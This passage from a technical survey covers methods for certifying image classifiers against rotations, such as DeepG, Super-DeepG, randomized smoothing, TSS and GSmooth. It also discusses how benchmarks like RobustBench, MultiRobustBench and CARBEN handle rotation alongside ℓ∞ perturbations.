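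### Why a box of pixel values is too loose

Programs that certify networks against ℓ∞ perturbations start from a range for each pixel value and compute which outputs are possible. For the half-black picture, a certificate for ε = 8/255 covers only about a tenth of a degree of rotation. Widening the ranges to include every rotation of up to 10° would give many pixels in that picture the full range from 0 to 1.

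The resulting box also contains many images that no rotation produces, because each pixel can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Suppose that one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 as the image turns, another darkens from 1 to 0 at the same rate, and the network classifies the image as "ship" if their sum minus 0.5 is positive. This value is 0.5 at every angle. But the box includes the case where both pixels are 0 and the value is −0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the classification stays the same.

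### Bounding each pixel by the angle

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the pixels linked by bounding each one with straight lines that depend on the angle. Their system, DeepG, finds two lines for each pixel value $p(\theta)$:

$$a\theta+b\ \le\ p(\theta)\ \le\ a'\theta+b'$$

In the example above, the lines would show that one pixel rises exactly as fast as the other falls. DeepG splits the range of angles into short pieces and finds the lower line for each piece as follows:

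1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles, and find the line that stays at or below every sampled value while lying as close to them as possible on average.
2. Work out how far the pixel could dip below this line at angles outside the sample.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

The upper line comes from the same steps in reverse. Balunović's team give an example for one pixel of a handwritten digit, with angles from 0 to 45°. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, and the best line below them is 1.07 − 0.90θ. The second step shows that the pixel's value could dip as much as 0.08 below this line. Subtracting that and a tolerance of 0.02 gives the final line, 0.97 − 0.90θ, which guarantees a value of at least 0.88 at 0.1 radians. A fixed range would have to extend down to 0.44 or lower at every angle.

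The second step turns a sample into a proof. It uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between the pixel and the line can change. Between angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$r(\theta)\ \ge\ r\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)-L\,\frac{\theta_2-\theta_1}{2}$$

If the gap is 0.03 at the middle of a piece 0.2° wide and changes by at most 0.2 per degree, it is at least 0.01 everywhere in that piece. Where this bound is too loose, DeepG splits the piece and repeats the calculation.

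A separate verifier then propagates the lines through the network one layer at a time. Most neurons output zero when their input is negative, which puts a bend in their response. Bounding that bend with straight lines loses some precision, though less when the range of angles is narrow. The image is certified if, on every piece of the angle range, the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for each other class.

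### How much DeepG leaves undecided

Balunović's team tested this on a small four-layer CIFAR-10 network with 71.2% clean accuracy, which they had trained with both random rotations and PGD. They took 100 test images and kept those the network labelled correctly. For rotations of up to 10° either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of these images, and boxes certified 28.4%. An attack with 100 random rotations fooled the network on 10.8% of them.

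These percentages fit 74 correctly labelled images, of which the attack fooled 8 and DeepG certified 65. That leaves one image undecided, so the network's worst-case accuracy on the 100 images is 65% or 66%.

The method is less conclusive when the attacker can adjust more than one parameter. For rotations of up to 2° combined with a slight slant of the image, the percentages are consistent with 72 correctly labelled images, of which 39 were certified, 4 were misclassified under attack and 29 were undecided. Large networks are also difficult to certify. On a ResNet with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy, DeepG certified 91.1% of images, but only for rotations of up to 2°, and the verifier took an average of 528 seconds per image.

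### ℓ∞ training makes the proof easier

Balunović and his co-authors also compared ways of training a handwritten-digit network to withstand shifts of up to 2 pixels:

| Training | Fooled by random shifts | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Random shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Random shifts and PGD | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Adding PGD to training with random shifts lowered the attack's success rate by only 3 percentage points, but raised the share of images certified by more than 30. The linear bounds on each pixel's value are loose, so a proof succeeds only if the network also tolerates the slack, which acts like added noise. ℓ∞ training can therefore make robustness to shifts much easier to prove, even when it does little to increase that robustness. The same probably applies to rotation, where the bounds are also loose.

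### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimization problem for every line. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction, split into 1° pieces, each CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 pixel values × 20 pieces × 2 lines = 122,880 problems. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced these with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one of the sampled values, because a line that touched none could be raised. Their system, Super-DeepG, tries each sampled value as the point of contact, calculates the best slope through it directly, and keeps the best line. It also cuts each 1° piece into 1,887 equal parts from the start, instead of repeatedly splitting the worst part, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels in parallel.

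DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10° on a CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG project. The network labelled 74 of the images correctly without rotation. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds, or 1.90 seconds with fewer sampled angles. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an older conventional processor.

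Cohen and colleagues also tested a faster verifier, FGV, which uses boxes and makes up for their looseness with extremely narrow pieces. On a network trained for FGV, with 80.47% clean accuracy, the two systems certified almost the same share of the 10,000 test images within 10° (63.2% for FGV and 63.1% for Super-DeepG) in about a second each. On the DeepG network, FGV certified no more than 23%, even with pieces two millionths of a degree wide. Boxes can therefore work for rotation, but apparently only on a network trained for them.

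*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one, which is more precise for wide pieces. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, it certified 91 of 100 images using 6° pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 86. But with 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified all 98 images that the network had labelled correctly, taking 0.40 seconds per image, so narrow pieces with simple bounds seem to be the better trade-off.

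### Tilting the camera instead of the picture

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the line-segment method to camera movements. Tilting a camera sideways (roll) has the same effect as rotating the picture. Pointing it up or down (pitch) or left or right (yaw) changes the perspective, so some parts of the picture stretch more than others.

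They tested a CIFAR-10 network from a public verification competition on 100 images, for movements from 0 to 5° in one direction:

| Camera movement | Verified |
|---|---|
| Roll | 69% |
| Pitch | 10% |
| Yaw | 7% |

Durand and colleagues suggest that the network does better on roll because training often includes rotated images and rotations are closer to pixel noise than changes of perspective. The verifier works with bounds that include some images no camera movement would produce, so the low figures for pitch and yaw don't show that an attacker could fool the network on 90% of images. These bounds get looser as the range widens. For yaw, the verified share was 34% for movements of up to 2.5° and 7% for up to 5°. Splitting the range into narrower pieces might raise both shares. Running an attack on the same images would show how many of the failures are real.

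Filling the edges with mirrored pixels instead of black raised the share of images verified for 2.5° of yaw from 34% to 42%. A certificate holds only for the fill and interpolation the verifier assumed, so one for black corners doesn't cover a photograph taken with a tilted camera.

### Voting over random angles

Randomized smoothing scales to large networks more easily because it needs only their predictions. It certifies a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the image, not the network itself. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) rotate the copies by angles drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This resembles the voting defence that Engstrom and colleagues tested, but adds a guarantee.

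If an attacker first turns the image by an angle γ, the bell curve is centred on γ instead. The old and new curves overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. Suppose that the leading label gets a share of at least $p_A$ of the vote and no other label gets more than $p_B$. The winner then stays the same whenever

$$|\gamma|\le\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%). With σ = 30° and shares of 90% and 10%, the vote withstands rotations of up to 38°. The program estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, 99% in this case, and not with certainty.

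The argument requires that two 15° turns of an image give the same result as one 30° turn. Interpolation breaks this assumption, because the second turn blurs an already blurred image. The random copies of an attacked image therefore differ slightly from the copies in the argument.

Fischer and colleagues deal with this by adding a second vote inside the first. They find a bound $E$ on the ℓ2 distance between an image turned twice and the same image turned once by the total angle. They add random noise to the pixels of each rotated copy many times and take the majority label, which provably stays the same under any change no larger than $E$. On CIFAR-10 they used $E$ = 0.55, a bound they expect to hold for at least 99% of images. With 200 rotations and 15,000 noisy versions of each, certifying one image takes about three million runs of the network, or nearly six minutes.

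| Rotations covered | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0° | 32% |
| Up to 10° | 30% |
| Up to 20° | 28% |
| Up to 30° | 25% |

These figures replace those in the conference version, which contained a programming error. The underlying network had 56% clean accuracy, so most of the loss occurs before any rotation. Widening the range from 0° to 30° lowers accuracy by only 7 more points. The main cause of the loss is evidently the pixel noise that the method needs to absorb the interpolation error.

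The simple vote, which omits the inner vote, provides no proof but is much more accurate. Under a worst-of-100 attack with rotations of up to 30°, an ordinary network scored 26% and the simple vote scored 85%. Both classified the same rotated images, so an attack tailored to the vote might lower its score.

Fischer et al. also point out a limitation of certificates like DeepG's. With pixel noise, a program can certify a ball around a possibly altered image that includes the original. With rotation, turning the received image back doesn't recover the original exactly. DeepG can therefore certify known test images, but it can't establish whether a newly received image has the same label as its unrotated original. One of Fischer's methods calculates the range of originals that could have produced the received image, but this takes a lot of computation and gives looser bounds.

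### Filling the gaps between sampled angles

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoid rotating an image twice. Their method turns the original by many sampled angles $\alpha_i$ and uses a vote over pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 ball of radius $R$ around each result. If every other rotated image falls inside one of these balls, the certificate covers the whole range $S$. With $\phi(x,\alpha)$ for the image $x$ turned by α, the condition is

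$$\max_{\alpha\in S}\ \min_i\ \|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2<R$$

This method checks a grid of angles, as a grid search does, but also proves that the network withstands the rotations between them. For the half-black picture, a ball of radius 0.5 covers about 0.3° on either side of a sampled angle, so about 32 balls would cover all rotations of up to 10°. Li and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, as DeepG does, to bound the distance at angles they haven't sampled.

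*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a second network to approximate the transformation. This network encodes the image and the angle separately, adds the two codes and decodes the sum into an image. Adding random noise to the angle and to the combined code gives the approximation the mathematical properties that certification needs. If the approximation differs from the true rotation by less than ε, the certified range shrinks to no less than $1-A\varepsilon$ of its size, where $A$ depends on the approximating network. The proof therefore requires a valid bound on this error.

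Hao's team compared certified CIFAR-10 accuracy for rotations of up to 10°:

| Method | How it works | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TSS | Pixel noise at many sampled angles | 70.6% |
| GSmooth | Noise inside an imitation of the rotation | 65.6% |
| DeepG | Lines for each pixel | 62.5% |
| Semanify-NN | An added layer that turns rotation into an ℓp problem | at most 49.37% |
| Fischer's methods | Vote over random angles | at most 34% |
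| Interval | Boxes | 20.2% |

GSmooth's main advantage is with changes that have no convenient formula, such as zoom blur. It does worse than TSS on rotation, and Hao and colleagues attribute the gap to TSS's more careful Lipschitz bound.

The ranking depends on the quality of the networks as well as the quality of the proofs. GSmooth's figure is for a 110-layer ResNet, while DeepG's is for the four-layer network. DeepG's figure is also based on 100 images, so its margin of error is about 10 points. DeepG's guarantee is certain, unlike those of the three smoothing methods. Fischer's corrected results include 37% for this range, slightly above the limit in the table.

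### Rotation and pixel noise together

A certificate against an attacker who rotates an image and then adds noise must cover both changes at once. DeepG combines rotation with scaling, shearing, brightness and contrast, but the attacker still chooses only a few numbers, whereas adding noise means choosing one for every pixel. In principle, one could lower each pixel's lower linear bound by 8/255, raise its upper bound by the same amount, and run the same verifier. Any resulting proof would be valid, but the looser bounds would make the verifier fail on more images.

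TSS can cover some pixel noise directly. If the balls have radius 0.5 and every rotated image lies within 0.4 of a sampled one, the certificate also covers any further change with an ℓ2 size below 0.1. But ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of 1.7. With smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.3, as Fischer's team used on CIFAR-10, certifying a radius that large would take more than a billion noisy copies, and the classifier would have to give nearly all of them the same label. No published certificate appears to cover rotations of up to 30° together with ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

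Even for rotation alone, the best-known certified figures on CIFAR-10 are for 10°, a third of the range that attacks commonly use. At 30°, Fischer certified 25% accuracy, far below the 82% that Engstrom's worst-of-10 network scored under a grid search over rotations. These are different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the grid search missed. On ImageNet, Li's team certified 30.4% accuracy for rotations of up to 30°.

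Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to verifying rotation alone. At Super-DeepG's speed, covering 30° either way in 1° pieces would take about 23 seconds per image. Adding shifts of up to 3 pixels either way, horizontally and vertically, in 0.2-pixel steps would raise the number of pieces from 60 to 54,000. Checking them all would take well over an hour per image even at the system's fastest rate on CIFAR-10, and each piece would take longer because the bounds would depend on two shifts as well as the angle.

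## What public benchmarks test and leave out

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attack, perturbation limits and test images. A public benchmark fixes those choices and applies them to every network. The best-known one for CIFAR-10 is RobustBench, a website and software library. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write in *RobustBench* that the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, but that it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the usual attacks.

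### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench has separate CIFAR-10 leaderboards for ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 8/255, ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, and common corruptions such as noise and fog. For the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards, the maintainers run AutoAttack on each network themselves instead of copying the score from its paper. If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further, they add that figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. The corruption leaderboard involves no attacker, and its score is an average over corruption types and severities.

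None of these lists covers rotation. In 2020 the RobustBench website announced a plan to add perturbation sets beyond ℓp balls. In 2022 the maintainers added new corruptions for ImageNet, including two kinds of motion blur, but not camera tilt. As of May 2026, Croce and colleagues still gave the project's scope as ℓ∞, ℓ2 and common corruptions. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the site with ordinary ones and found four tracks, all ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

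RobustBench accepts a network only if it meets three conditions:

- its gradients are not zero in general, so that gradient-based attacks have something to work with;
- it gives the same output every time it receives the same image;
- it does not solve an optimization problem while classifying, because attackers can't easily compute gradients through one.

Defences that break these rules often make attacks fail without making the network much more robust. Engstrom and colleagues' voting defence against rotation breaks the second rule because it classifies randomly rotated copies of an image. A version that always used the same angles would comply.

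### The ℓ∞ record

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71% if only leaderboard entries count, and 74.97% otherwise. As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was a very large wide ResNet (WRN-94-16) with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it with 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th on the same list, with 44.04% robust accuracy.

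The 74.97% comes from a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Wu, Song and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* and tested it with AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 95.76%. RobustBench's rules don't seem to exclude this network, but it was not on the list in April 2026.

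Other high scores are harder to compare with these. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a finished network, raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a more useful one then lowered the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second. Bunzel's comparison uses the 75.28% figure and names MeanSparse as the most robust model, an easy mistake to make because RobustBench has two columns of robust accuracy.

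Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image and then smooth it before classification. Their best network scores 74.32% under standard AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that accounts for the randomness. RobustBench's rules forbid this randomness.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gave Bartoldson's network a new final layer that compares each image with a typical example of each class. The new layer raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% under an attack designed for it. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the batch, so an image's predicted label can change with the images tested alongside it. It is not obvious how a leaderboard that scores each image separately could account for this.

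RobustBench gives no rotation score for Bartoldson's network, so its rank doesn't indicate how well the network recognises rotated images. The network's weights are public, so it would be straightforward to test it on Engstrom's 775-point grid.

The ℓ∞ ranking can mislead even for changes that RobustBench does cover. In an example on the project's page, Croce and colleagues test four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog:

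| Network | Under ℓ∞ attack | In heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended wide ResNet | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| ℓ∞-trained wide ResNet (WRN-34-20) | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| ℓ∞-trained wide ResNet (WRN-28-10), with extra training images | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The undefended network does far better on fog than the other three, and the least ℓ∞-robust of those three comes second. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruptions.

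### Benchmarks with many attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench* to rank networks on many attacks at once. They tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack, including ℓp perturbations, colour changes and spatial changes, each at 20 strengths. Defences had made progress on average, but under the worst of the 180 attacks every network did worse than random guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

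Its spatial tests include the pixel-displacement attack by Xiao and colleagues but not a rotation of the whole image. The attack set in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* also includes that attack and omits whole-image rotation.

A rotation is one particular pattern of pixel displacements, so an attack that displaces pixels individually can in principle imitate it if allowed to move each pixel far enough. Turning a CIFAR-10 image by 30° moves the middle of each edge by 8 pixels and the corners by 11. An attack limited to displacements of 1 pixel could imitate only rotations of up to about 2.6°. The attack by Xiao and colleagues has no fixed limit, but its smoothness penalty discourages large turns.

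Results in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* suggest that the choice of perturbation matters in practice. Its PGD-trained network would rank far ahead of the undefended one on a benchmark that used only ℓ∞ perturbations, but far behind it on one that used only rotations. The weakness of gradient steps probably exaggerates this reversal, but a good ℓ∞ score clearly can't replace a grid search over angles.

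Continual robust training addresses a related problem, in which the defender learns about new attacks only after training a network. The trainer fine-tunes the network on each new attack as it appears. To avoid losing robustness to the old ones, the trainer also penalizes how far the attacks move the logits. The idea is that two attacks can't produce very different losses if both leave the logits nearly unchanged. For the cross-entropy loss, a simple version of the bound is

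$$|L(x_1)-L(x_2)|\le\sqrt2\,(d_1+d_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the images that the two attacks produce from the same original, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the straight-line distances by which they move the logits. With distances of 0.1 and 0.2, the losses differ by at most 0.42.

The bound would apply to rotations only if they also moved the logits very little. A penalty on logit movement under noise or snow doesn't ensure that. The trainer would have to add rotations to the attacks, or at least measure how far rotations move the logits.

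### CARBEN and attacks in sequence

Hsiung and colleagues' leaderboard, CARBEN, includes rotations of up to 10° in either direction. Their composite attack can apply six changes one after another: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and ℓ∞ noise.

The order matters. If the attacker adds noise and then rotates the image, interpolation blurs the noise. If the attacker rotates first, the noise stays sharp. Six changes can come in 720 different orders, so the attack searches for a harmful one with gradients. It starts by letting each stage be a mixture of all the changes:

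$$x^{(i)}=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{(i-1)}\big)$$

Here $A_j$ is the $j$-th change, $x^{(i)}$ is the image after stage $i$, and the weights in each row and column of $Z$ add up to 1. With only rotation and noise, the first stage might be 70% rotated image and 30% noisy image. The attack adjusts the weights to raise the loss, then rounds them to the nearest real order, which in this example puts rotation first. It also adjusts the strength of each change with PGD-style updates.

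Hsiung's team use the same attack in their training method, generalized adversarial training, which generates composite examples for each batch and updates the network on them. Training can start from scratch or from a network that is already ℓ∞-robust. The method resembles the composed training of Rowe and colleagues, but it adds colour changes and uses a narrower range of angles. Networks trained this way withstood combined changes much better than networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations alone.

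A score from this work is hard to interpret unless you know which changes it covers. Under rotation alone, the four published ℓ∞-trained networks kept 77% to 80% accuracy, but the TRADES network kept only 8.1% under the five changes other than noise. Its true accuracy under all six can't be higher than that, because an attacker can leave the noise out. The undefended wide ResNet did better under the five changes, but its accuracy under all six is zero because noise alone makes it misclassify every image.

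The wide ResNet that scores 17.37% on CARBEN also ranks 12th on RobustBench's ℓ∞ list. The two scores come from different attacks, and neither measures accuracy under rotation alone. Even a good CARBEN score for rotation would leave angles from 10° to 30° untested.

### Which changes should a benchmark include?

The main advantage of ℓ∞ is that it gives a precise standard. One number limits how much each pixel can change, a change of 8/255 hardly ever alters what a picture shows, and years of work on attacks have made the scores fairly reliable. Croce and colleagues consider robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient. They also mention benefits outside security, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks or are easier to interpret.

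Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers have to keep their changes so small. Bartoldson's network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, and an attacker who can choose which image to submit could simply use one of those. This is a strong objection to presenting ℓ∞ accuracy as a measure of security. It is weaker against Croce and colleagues, who treat ℓ∞ robustness as a minimum requirement for a reliable network, not as a description of real attacks.

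Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) make a nearly opposite complaint in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large because simple detection programs and even people can spot AutoAttack's images almost every time. They also found that these attacks are easier to detect at higher resolutions, so results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger photographs.

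One reply is that AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, whereas an attacker who knows about the detector could look for a perturbation that fools both it and the classifier. Another is Gilmer's argument that many attackers don't mind if a person notices the change. Neither reply answers the point about resolution, which also applies to rotation tests. Under Engstrom's grid search, an ordinary network kept far more of its accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

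The best argument for testing rotation is that it happens without an attacker. Accuracy on random rotations is a better measure of these accidental errors than accuracy on the worst of 775 combinations, because people taking photographs don't search for the worst one. But random tests can miss a large weakness, as they did for Engstrom's augmented network, and anyone who can resubmit a picture at several angles can exploit that weakness.

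The range of angles is also a convention. Engstrom's team allowed rotations up to 30° and Hsiung's up to 10°, and there is no reason based on cameras or objects to prefer either limit. A rotation test also needs rules for shifts, interpolation and empty corners, whereas an ℓ∞ test needs only ε. But the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is a convention too, and rotation tests don't have to use a single range. A grid search up to 30° already includes the results for 10° and 20°, so a leaderboard could list all three.

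In some ways a rotation leaderboard would be easier to run than the ℓ∞ one. Grid search needs only the network's predicted labels, so masked gradients wouldn't affect it, and RobustBench could drop its rules about gradients and optimization loops. The grid takes 775 trials per image, while the black-box part of AutoAttack alone can take 5,000. The maintainers would have to guard against networks that overfit the test, for example by learning to recognise black corners or being trained on the exact angles in the grid. Testing with several corner fills and shifting the grid by a small random amount for each evaluation would make both much harder.
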